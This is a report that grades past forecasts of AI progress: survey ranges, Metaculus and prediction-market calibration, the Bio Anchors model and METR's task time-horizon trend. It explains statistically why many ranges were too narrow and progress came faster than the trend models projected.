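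Carlini gives the limit of one half for the contest question and describes similar overconfidence on the others. His form may have narrowed some ranges, as Hypermind's did. One question didn't accept answers above $3 trillion, and many respondents reached that maximum for 2030.

Carlini has yet to grade the 2027 questions, but several are nearly settled. On programming and mathematics, many ranges were too low. By February 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a rating in the top 1% on the contest site Codeforces. In September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems at the world finals for university programming teams, one more than the best human team. One of the models was unreleased, so the result may not count as "off-the-shelf", but a range that ended at 90% was almost certainly too low. Some respondents had put the upper end below 50%, which Carlini thought was probably already wrong when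 they answered.

Many respondents also thought AI would probably prove no new theorems. Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by August AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs or counterexamples. Ranges that stopped at or just above zero have missed, unless Carlini's rules exclude most of these results. Respondents were also too pessimistic about prices. The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 already cost about $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and Carlini expected anyone whose range left out $1 to be wrong.

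Respondents appear to have expected too much change in jobs and public opinion. Many gave ranges for US unemployment that excluded 4%, and some expected more than 10%. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Carlini was surprised that most people seemed to expect 20% of the public to name AI as the most important issue. In Gallup's December 2025 poll, about 1% named the closest category, and the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) reported no increase by mid-2026.

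A yes-or-no question about whether AI would be supported by advertising is harder to grade. Respondents were confident that this would not happen before 2027. According to FutureSearch (2026), OpenAI had opened its platform to advertisers in 89 countries by October 2026, and more than 100,000 had used it. However, FutureSearch's 50% range for OpenAI's annualized advertising revenue at the end of the year is only $1.4 billion to $2.38 billion, a small part of the company's income. Respondents were wrong if any advertising counts as support, but not if advertising has to cover most of the costs.

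### Cotra's forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra entered her forecasts for 2025 a week before OpenAI announced o3. She expected too much progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath and, like most respondents, too little revenue. She still finished third because the leaderboard ranked respondents against each other.

For 2026, she published median forecasts of five quantities on Planned Obsolescence, with 20th and 80th percentiles for four of them. Each pair of percentiles bounds a 60% range, so two outcomes in five should fall outside their ranges even if she is well calibrated. Three of the ranges can be compared with recent figures.

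| Quantity at the end of 2026 | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software tasks AI completes half the time | 15 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours | Up to 27 hours in November |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $60 billion | $110 billion | $300 billion | At least $121 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 7% | No rise by mid-2026 from about 1% |

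In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% margin of 5 to 66 hours. In another post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called her January forecasts "much too conservative" and guessed that the true figure would be above 100 hours by the end of the year. METR then built harder tasks, and in November it estimated that the best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on them. If that figure stands, Cotra's January range will have contained the result and her later guess will have been too high. The comparison is loose, because the tasks have changed and Cotra had doubted that METR could build ones long enough to measure the true figure.

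Cotra's revenue range looks likely to contain the actual figure. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI at over $40 billion and Anthropic at $65 billion by the end of the summer. Anthropic had reached about $81 billion by 31 October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). If OpenAI's revenue has not fallen since August, the total is at least $121 billion. Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud platforms and OpenAI counts only its own share, but no plausible adjustment for this would move the total out of the range. Cotra had made the range wide after the miss in 2025, with an upper end five times the lower one. Her median of $110 billion was low by her own reasoning. She described it as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure, and a fivefold increase would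 have been about $150 billion.

Public concern may fall below Cotra's range. AI Digest put it at 0.625% for December 2025, while Cotra used 1% for that month as her starting point. If the level hasn't changed since then, it is within her range by her figure but below it by AI Digest's.

Cotra also listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. She graded all ten in August, with a lot of help from two AI models. Of the five likely tasks, AI had clearly done two, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple two-hour game from a one-paragraph prompt. A coherent four-minute video seemed close, and nobody had shown an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish.

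Of the five harder tasks, AI may have done only one, which was writing a mathematics or theoretical computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. It had produced the results, but several people told Cotra that it couldn't explain them well enough. AI had not planned a wedding or matched top players at the game Slay the Spire 2. If Cotra is well calibrated, AI should complete about four of the likely tasks and one of the unlikely ones by the end of the year, and the August count was on track for that. Cotra thought AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

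In January she also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and a 0.5% chance that humanity would permanently lose control of some AI systems. Neither has happened, but with probabilities this low, that is only weak evidence that her forecasts were accurate.

### The 2026 survey

The AI Futures Project announced a new edition of the AI Digest survey on 17 January 2026, and the survey closed eight days later. According to Lifland, it covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion. The forecasts are for the end of December 2026, so there are no final grades yet, and AI Digest does not appear to have published the respondents' medians or ranges.

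Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has copies of two of the questions, and their prices give some idea of what people expected. The first, *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, is about an index that combines 37 benchmarks in a single score. In April 2026 its prices implied an 80% range of roughly 165 to 184. The index stood at 161 in the middle of the year and was rising by about 15 points a year, according to the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update*. At that rate it would end the year near 167, close to both the bottom of the traders' range and Cotra's median of 169.

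The second question is how quickly METR's time horizons are doubling. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders gave about a 53% chance to a figure below four months. METR's own estimate in November was 3.6 months, but the survey's own method is to fit a line through the record-setting models of the previous twelve months.

Lifland, who decides the results, must exclude any AI score that cost more than paying people to do equally well on the same tasks. Some of the scores he uses to grade the ranges could therefore be lower than the reported records.

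## Metaculus and the prediction markets

Surveys and tournaments collect forecasts on a few fixed occasions, but people on Metaculus and in prediction markets can revise theirs until a question closes. A grader therefore has to choose which day's forecast to grade, and that choice can change the grade as much as the forecasters' skill does.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus users answer a numerical question by drawing a probability curve over the possible answers, which they can build from up to five simpler curves. The platform combines all the users' curves into a "Community Prediction". According to Metaculus, it counts only each user's latest forecast and gives newer forecasts more weight. The kth forecast, counting from the oldest, gets a weight proportional to e^√k. Among 100 forecasts, the newest ten therefore carry about 43% of the weight, so a small group of active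 users can move the combined forecast within days.

Metaculus combines users' whole probability curves, so its range widens when users disagree, much like the averaged curves of Grace and colleagues. It displays the median and the two quartiles, which means most readers see only a 50% range.

By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user renews it. This works for questions that last a few months, but the question about "weakly general" AI opened in January 2020 and closes in January 2200, so a forecast on it could stand for 18 years without being renewed.

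Until November 2024 the platform also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with good track records and pushed the result away from the middle. Some analyses below graded that version.

### Turning prices into a range

A market price gives only one probability, so a grader needs several contracts on the same quantity, each with a different threshold, to get a range. For example, traders might bet on whether the best score on a benchmark will exceed 60, 70, 80 or 90.

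| Contract | Price | Implied chance of a score at or below that level |
|---|---|---|
| Above 60 | 95 cents | 5% |
| Above 70 | 75 cents | 25% |
| Above 80 | 35 cents | 65% |
| Above 90 | 5 cents | 95% |

The 10th percentile lies between 60, where the cumulative probability is 5%, and 70, where it is 25%. If the probability is spread evenly between those values, the 10th percentile is 62.5, because 10% is a quarter of the way from 5% to 25%. The same method puts the 90th percentile at about 88, so the traders' 80% range is 62.5 to about 88.

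Markets with a series of deadlines work the same way, but the deadlines often cover too short a period. If "by the end of 2025" costs 20 cents, "by the end of 2026" 45 cents and "by the end of 2027" 65 cents, the median is around March 2027. The 10% date is before the first deadline and the 90% date is after the last, so these prices can't give an 80% range.

Real ladders have other problems. Manifold's *When would AI first get a gold medal or equivalent in IMO* had prices of 8% for 2024, 77% for 2025, 5% for 2026 and 10% for later years. Spreading the 77% evenly over 2025 gives an 80% range from early January 2025 to the end of 2026, but the Olympiad takes place in July, so the range should start in July 2025. The ladder had also attracted little trading. It implied an 85% chance of gold by the end of 2025, while a separate Manifold market on almost the same event stood at 58%.

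In a busy market, traders could profit from such a gap by buying the cheaper contract and selling the more expensive one, but Metaculus users can't because they don't trade with each other. The community's probabilities in Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) were 17% for 2025, 32% for 2026, 23.8% for 2027 and 35.8% for later. These add up to 108.6%, so a grader has to scale them down to 100% before reading off a range. Even then, about a third of the probability falls after 2027, a period the question doesn't divide into years.

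### The first check of the record

In July 2021 an analyst examined 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus. Open Philanthropy (2023) later described the result as weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected progress too soon. Of the 16 numerical outcomes, only two fell inside the forecasts' middle 50% range. Progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in the other eight.

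If the ranges were well calibrated and the questions independent, about eight outcomes should have fallen inside the ranges, and the chance of two or fewer doing so would be about 0.2%.

The questions were not independent, however. Bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips, which pushed one outcome far outside its range, and a shock like that can affect every question about the cost of computing. An unusually fast or slow period for AI could also move many results together, but that can't be the main explanation here, because eight outcomes missed on the fast side and six on the slow side. The two outcomes inside their ranges were both slightly slower than forecast. Even if the 16 questions held only as much information as eight independent ones, well-calibrated ranges would produce one or fewer hits in eight less than 4% of the time, so these ranges were very probably too narrow.

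The analyst read each forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, when many questions had attracted few users. Both successful ranges were for the count of papers researchers would publish on a topic, a number that changes fairly steadily.

On questions about dates, forecasters had, if anything, expected AI events too soon, once the analyst counted events that had not happened as well as those that had. The community had given five events at least a 75% chance of happening by the time of the analysis, and only two clearly had. Of six others given a chance between 25% and 75%, two had happened. The seven events that had happened, out of 41, gave the opposite impression when taken alone. Six came earlier than forecast, and five came before the date by which the community had given them a 25% chance, but a list of events that have already happened favours early arrivals.

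The yes-or-no questions showed the same pattern. Of 41 possible developments, the median forecasts implied that about 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the events were independent, 11 or fewer would happen about 2.5% of the time. The Brier score did not reflect this shortfall: it was 0.203, almost exactly the score expected from perfectly calibrated forecasts with the same probabilities.

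### The AI Progress Tournament

In his 2023 analysis for Open Philanthropy, Prieto graded the 69 tournament questions that had clear answers. For each, he found the outcome's percentile in the Metaculus Prediction as it stood when the question closed. He found no overall bias towards predicting too much or too little progress, but the results differed by type of question.

| Type of question | Example | Forecasters' error |
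|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a language or image test | Expected too little progress |
| Computing power | Performance of graphics chips per dollar | Expected too much |
| Publications | New papers in a branch of machine learning | Expected too many |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but compatible with no bias |

The gap between benchmarks and the first two other types was too large to be plausibly due to chance. It fits the idea that AI improved quickly on tests while its wider effects lagged behind. But Open Philanthropy warns that some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One is the computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run simulations, and some of the best have no graphics chips. Another, the number of papers over six months, may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the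 questions also came due before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Prieto's percentiles also give some evidence about coverage. When a forecast's median was too high, the outcome was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. With well-calibrated ranges, only one in five of these outcomes would fall below the 10th percentile, so the forecasts gave far too little probability to low outcomes. The lack of an overall lean suggests that about half of all the forecasts were too high. If so, more than a quarter of all outcomes fell below the 10th percentile, compared with the tenth expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

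The absence of overall bias is therefore not evidence that the ranges were the right width. The statistical test behind that finding would miss quite large errors. With 69 questions, it rejects the forecasts only if the share of outcomes below some percentile is off by about 16 percentage points or more.

About 70% of the forecasts beat a flat curve, which gives every answer on the question's scale the same probability. The average log score, which is higher when a forecast puts more probability near the outcome, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. That comparison is somewhat unfair because many tournament questions closed over a year before their outcomes, unusually early for Metaculus. Within the tournament, though, forecasts made about two years ahead scored no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

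Prize money didn't obviously improve scores either, and scores were unrelated to the number of forecasters, which ranged from 25 to 100. An earlier set of Metaculus questions, answered by top forecasters and AI safety experts, had a much better average log score of 1.77, but it included only 11 numerical questions.

### Metaculus's own review

In May 2023 Metaculus (2023) published a review covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 numerical ones. It was partly a reply to a claim, based on a smaller set of questions, that the platform's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance.

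| Forecast | Yes-or-no questions (Brier) | Numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

Lower scores are better in both columns. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to whole distributions. It treats the forecast as a series of yes-or-no forecasts about whether the answer will be below a given value, and averages their Brier scores over every value on the scale.

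The community's score was 17% better than the baseline on yes-or-no questions and 44% better on numerical ones. Metaculus concluded that both kinds of forecast were clearly useful. But the baseline for numerical questions is easy to beat because it spreads its probability evenly over the whole scale. If the question writer doubles the scale's length, the forecasters' CRPS halves, even though they know no more than before.

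The CRPS also gives only a limited penalty to narrow ranges that miss, since it can never exceed 1, while the log score's penalty has no limit. One of the review's authors acknowledged in the discussion below it that the community had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions with the worst scores. The Metaculus Prediction increased this overconfidence by pushing forecasts further from the middle, which may be why it did better than the community on yes-or-no questions but not on numerical ones.

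In Metaculus's simulation of the yes-or-no questions, a perfectly calibrated community scored worse than 0.207 almost a quarter of the time. The forecasts could therefore have been well calibrated, but 64 questions are too few to tell. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* later found that Metaculus's ranges contained the 2023 scores on both MATH and MMLU, which also counts in Metaculus's favour.

Metaculus last edited the review in March 2024 and doesn't appear to have repeated it. Its published analyses since then mostly compare human forecasters with AI ones, on questions about many subjects. Any update would have to deal with overdue questions. After the 2021 analysis, the person who wrote many of them said he would resolve up to 40 within weeks, but he had not done so 18 months later.

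### Olympiad medals and general AI

Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) opened soon after Google DeepMind came within a point of gold. Late that year, the middle 50% range ran from June 2025 to August 2026, with a median of November 2025. In early 2025, it ran from 27 June 2025 to 13 September 2026, with a median of 1 December 2025. No Olympiad is held in December, so the median was the midpoint of a smooth curve spanning two contests.

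The models that reached gold in July 2025 were experimental, so their results don't settle a question about publicly available models. But the 2026 contest also took place before the end of the range. It seems very likely that a public model had reached gold by then, which would put the outcome inside the range.

Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had a wider range. Its last recorded quartiles before the 2025 contest were 26 June 2025 and 21 March 2028, with a median of 15 August 2026. In November 2025, DeepSeek released a model with downloadable weights that reached gold level on that year's problems. If Metaculus accepts this result, the outcome was inside the range. If the rules require something more, the forecast can't be graded until a later system qualifies or the range ends in March 2028.

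These forecasts look much better than the 2.3% chance that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave to gold by 2025, but the people who made them had seen two more years of progress, including DeepMind's near miss.

Metaculus forecasters did worse on the equivalent programming contest. The last interquartile range in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* (2022) ran from 1 March 2025 to 17 December 2026, and an earlier one began on 17 March 2025. Metaculus dated the achievement to 3 February 2025, before either range began. An 80% range may still have contained that date, because it would have started earlier than the interquartile range.

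Metaculus also has two long-running questions about general AI. The harder one requires a system to pass a Turing test (conversing so that people can't tell it from a human) and tests of robotics, knowledge and programming. In a single week in 2022, its median moved from 2043 to 2039. In March 2023, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) put the median about ten years away, or 2033. Longterm Wiki gives a more recent median of mid-2030, with a middle 50% range of 2026 to 2039.

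These moves were large, but the later median still falls inside the middle half of the 2022 forecast. After that week's change, the community gave a 30% chance of general AI within eight years, or by about 2030, which puts the later median near the forecast's 30th percentile. This only mildly supports the earlier range. A sound range should contain a later median more often than it contains the outcome, because the later forecasters still don't know everything that will happen.

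Forecasts on the easier question moved even more sharply. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the community's previous forecast. The median was 2028 in October 2022 and around the middle of 2025 by March 2023. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2026, with quartiles in 2025 and 2029. The March 2023 median date has passed without such a system, but the early 2025 range still has more than two years left.

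### Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi

The largest set of graded AI markets comes from the play-money site Manifold. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares prices with outcomes at three points in each market's life. For each topic, it reports how much prices improved on the *base rate*, the share of markets that resolved yes. The Brier scores below are calculated from those figures. Some markets belong to more than one topic.

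| Topic | Markets | Always quoting the base rate | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Technical AI timelines | 962 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |

Early prices on AI questions were only a little more accurate than the base rate. Across all subjects, prices were about eight points too high on average three days after opening, and one point too high shortly before resolution. The early bias may be smaller for AI, because the average includes over 6,000 markets on New Year's resolutions for 2024, where traders greatly overestimated how many people would keep them.

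Metaculus may be somewhat more accurate than Manifold. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions that appeared on both platforms and found a Brier score of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, where lower is better. But the questions weren't a random sample and weren't specifically about AI.

People bet real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, but these markets offer much less to grade. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) started from about 194,000 markets and classified 6,797 as potentially useful. Only dozens tracked AI, with $25 million in trades, and many of those asked which company would have the top model on a given date. Kalshi runs weekly markets on this question and settles them with a ranking based on users' votes. Such markets can't test whether anyone had a good range for AI progress over several years.

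The study gives no separate calibration figure for AI. Among useful markets in general, Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in those that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025. The large sums traded on these platforms are therefore little reason to trust their AI prices more than Metaculus's forecasts.

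### How the snapshot date changes the grade

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* covered the period up to the end of 2025. Its price was 45% at one point before the contest and 82% at another. Because the event happened, the first price has a Brier score of 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast, and the second has a score of 0.03. An advocate or a critic of prediction markets could quote whichever score suited them.

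Forecasts recorded late in a question's life score better even when forecasters gain no skill. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event probability p can expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50%. If news then moves the forecast to 95% or 5%, the expected score falls to just under 0.05. Short questions have a similar advantage, because people usually know more about the next few weeks than about the next few years. The yes-or-no questions in the 2021 check ran for a median of only 77 days.

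Coverage doesn't automatically rise in this way. Well-calibrated 50% ranges contain the outcome half the time whether they are read a year or a day ahead, although the later ranges will be narrower. But forecasters can be overconfident at long horizons and well calibrated at short ones, in which case a late snapshot hides the earlier overconfidence.

For dates, a late snapshot can instead make good forecasts look bad. A date forecast can only put probability on days still to come. If a grader always uses the range from the day before the event, the lower quartile will nearly always fall after the event, and almost every event will count as an early miss. The programming medal came less than four weeks before the lower quartile of the last forecast, so that miss is weaker evidence against the forecasters than a miss against a range from 2023 would be.

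Halfway points cause another problem, because nobody knows when a market is halfway to resolution until it resolves. The Manifold study also excluded markets that lasted less than a week or ended with fewer than three traders, facts nobody could have known in advance. Its author accepted this criticism but found the problem hard to correct, partly because Manifold overwrites a market's planned closing date when the market resolves early.

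Averaging scores over a question's whole life avoids having to choose a single day to grade. Metaculus did this in its 2023 review, and Hypermind (2026) averages each market's daily Brier scores before averaging across markets. But the average still mixes early forecasts with late ones, so months near 99% on the correct outcome can offset a poor start. Someone making a plan in January 2024 could use only the ranges available then. To test those ranges, a grader has to fix that date in advance and include every question open on it.

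## Trend models with error bands: Bio Anchors and task time horizons

A trend model stays fixed once its author publishes it, so a grader doesn't have to choose among daily forecasts as on Metaculus. But the grader does have to work out what the model's error band covers. Suppose a quantity has doubled every year for a decade. Someone who fits a straight line to its logarithm gets a growth rate with a margin of error, and from these a range for any later year. With enough past data, the margin almost disappears. But the range assumes that growth will continue at the same rate, and past data can only show that it has been steady so far.

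*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends a trend line through AI time horizons and gives 90% bands for the dates when the line will reach a working day, week, month and year. Its caveats are unusually explicit. The bands reflect only the choice of AI models used to fit the line, not uncertainty about the test tasks, and the dates hold only if the trend continues. Two older trend models have been public long enough to compare with later data.

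### How Bio Anchors produces a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were graded above, wrote a report known as Bio Anchors. It estimates when AI will become "transformative", meaning it changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra compared the computing needed to train such a system with the computing that the largest training run could use each year. The forecast date is the first year in which the largest run could use enough to train the system.

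Nobody knew how much computing was needed, so Cotra made several guesses from biology. Some start from the computing power of a human brain and differ in whether the AI must learn to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. The highest guess counts all the computation in animals' brains throughout evolution. She weighted these guesses and combined them into one wide distribution. To estimate how much computing would be available, she projected spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Better algorithms need less computing for the same result, so she multiplied the amount of computing by the algorithms' efficiency to get "effective compute".

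If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the waiting time is:

years = log(computing needed ÷ computing available) / log(yearly growth factor)

Suppose effective compute has to grow by a factor of 10¹², which is roughly the gap in the model. At 3.6-fold growth a year, that takes about 22 years, and a tenfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by less than two years. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes under 12 years. The growth rate therefore matters far more than the strange biological guesses that attracted much of the criticism.

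### Which inputs were wrong

The two growth rates in that example are the forecast and the later measurement. In February 2026, Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's estimates in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. John Crox had gathered Epoch's figures a year earlier to grade Tom Davidson's successor to Bio Anchors.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
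|---|---|---|
| Computing used in the largest training runs | 2.8-fold (implied) | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. She ignored the growing length of training runs, which explains part of the gap in the first row. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale.

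Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. In her main source, the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved about every 16 months. She also had a colleague's summary of older work on six other kinds of problem, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. She reasoned that progress on a transformative system would be slower than on such narrow tasks, because researchers couldn't optimise for it directly. Her forecast of 30% a year means a halving time of about 32 months, compared with under eight for Epoch's estimate.

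Even a range covering all her sources would therefore have missed. With a halving time of 13 months, closing the gap in the example would have taken nearly 17 years. Alexander explains that algorithms improve at very different rates on different tasks, and that researchers had already made the easy gains on AlexNet.

Cotra gave no checkable range for algorithmic progress. Two years after the report, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and the price trend as single values. All the width in the final distribution therefore came from the other inputs.

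One input with a stated range was Cotra's estimate that machine learning in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, or roughly 30 to 3,000 times less efficient. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports David Schneider-Joseph's objection that most of her comparisons came from other technologies, such as dialysis machines and kidneys or solar panels and leaves, and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. But at Cotra's own rate of 30% a year, algorithms improve 190-fold in 20 years, which is more than the 100-fold width of her range. The same range can't have been right for dates 20 years apart, and the comparisons give no reason to prefer 2020.

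### What the final distribution can be graded on

According to an earlier review on Astral Codex Ten, Bio Anchors gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100. As of December 2026, it is too early to grade the forecast's 10–90% range. Transformative AI could still arrive before the range starts in 2031, but it can't arrive too late for the range this century, because the 90% year is after 2100.

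Alexander nevertheless treats the Bio Anchors median as about twenty years too late. He puts current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and notes that Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the median of those estimates. His judgment depends on whose estimates are used. In 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel still implied a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by about 2057, which is later than Cotra's date, although the definitions differ.

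Alexander also finds it encouraging that the model works so well once its inputs are corrected. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's version, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development, the median moved from 2043 to 2030. That date matches what many people in the field now believe, but no event has yet confirmed it. The measured inputs are stronger evidence, and they grew far faster than the model projected for its first five years.

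Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, had expected a new approach to AI to make such calculations obsolete. Alexander thinks that hasn't happened, and that progress has been about as smooth as Cotra assumed. The forecast went wrong without a break in the trend, because Cotra had the wrong slope, and the model gave no range for it.

### METR's time horizon trend

METR's model is simpler because it extends one measured trend, whose slope has a published range. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a second to about 30 hours. They paid skilled professionals to do most of the longer ones and timed the successful attempts. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

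For each model, they fitted a curve that relates success to task length:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length h, and h is its time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and about 15 minutes at 80%.

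A straight line fitted to the logarithms of these horizons gave a doubling time of 212 days, or seven months, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. Kwa and colleagues got the interval by resampling the tasks and attempts in their data 10,000 times and refitting the line each time.

The recent trend looked faster. The doubling time was 191 days for models from 2023 to 2025 on the longer tasks, and 104 days for models from 2024 alone. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in the 104-day figure because it came from few models over a short period. For their main forecast, they extended the long-run trend to a horizon of 167 hours, a month of human work. Their central estimate for reaching it was late 2029, with an 80% range from late 2028 to early 2031.

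### Twenty months later

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in November 2026 that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reached up to 27 hours. The original interval, extrapolated from a one-hour horizon in March 2025, allows only for much shorter horizons than that.

| Date | At 249 days per doubling | At 212 days | At 171 days | METR's estimate |
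|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 2.0 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.5 hours | 3.0 hours | 3.9 hours | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) |
| November 2026 | 5.4 hours | 7.3 hours | 11.8 hours | Up to 27 hours |

Going from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 128 days (4.2 months). That is well below the interval's lower end of 171 days. Twenty-seven hours is 3.7 times what the central trend implies and 2.3 times what the fastest trend in the interval does.

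An interval for the slope leaves out uncertainty about the starting point, so it is narrower than an interval for one model's score. METR's later estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 95% interval of 32 to 106 minutes. Starting at 106 minutes and doubling every 171 days gives about 21 hours, still short of 27 hours. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet already raises the projection, because that model lay above the long-run trend line.

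The trend for 2024 alone, which Kwa and colleagues trusted less, would have given 58 hours. The outcome fell between the two trends they reported, closer to the faster one. By August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) already put that year's doubling time at around 135 days in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

### New tasks and uncertain measurements

METR changed its tests between the forecast and the outcome, which could create an apparent change in the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks in January. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set and 131 with the new one. Some of that difference came from lower scores for old models, with the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%. But the trend also accelerated on the old set, which gave a doubling time of 109 days for models since 2024.

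METR changed the tasks again for the November report. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The new figures aren't quite consistent with the old ones. A horizon that reached 27 hours by doubling every 3.6 months would have been about 34 minutes in March 2025, not an hour. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 in November would imply a doubling time of nearly eight months, slower than the original trend. Comparing single models on different tests can therefore overstate or understate progress.

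Long horizons are also hard to measure. In January METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take. By the spring, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. The lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 44% of the central estimate. If the 27-hour figure were equally uncertain, its lower end would be about 12 hours, almost exactly the upper end of the original interval. The November tasks were meant to reduce this problem, so the figure is probably less uncertain than that.

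Errors in the human task times affect the doubling time much less than they affect any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For example, if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, all the horizons double and the doubling time stays the same. The November doubling time of about 110 days is 36% below the lower end of the 2025 interval, so errors of this kind are too small to explain the difference. METR may have used more skilled people on harder tasks, which would distort the doubling time, but this has not been tested.

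The forecast might get a different grade if judged on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Kwa and colleagues had said that their statements about real software work depended on the trend in their tests carrying over to it. The forecast can therefore be too fast for the work a company wants done even if it is too slow for the tasks METR measures.

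### What happens to the forecast for one-month tasks

METR's 80% range for one-month tasks can't be graded yet, but AI now looks likely to reach that task length before the range begins. Going from November's estimate of 27 hours to 167 hours, or one month of work, takes 2.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months each, that would happen in September 2027, more than a year before the range begins. Even if the doubling time returned to seven months at once, the date would be around June 2028, still slightly too early. The date would fall within the range, in early 2029, if the true horizon in November was 12 hours and the doubling time also returned to seven months.

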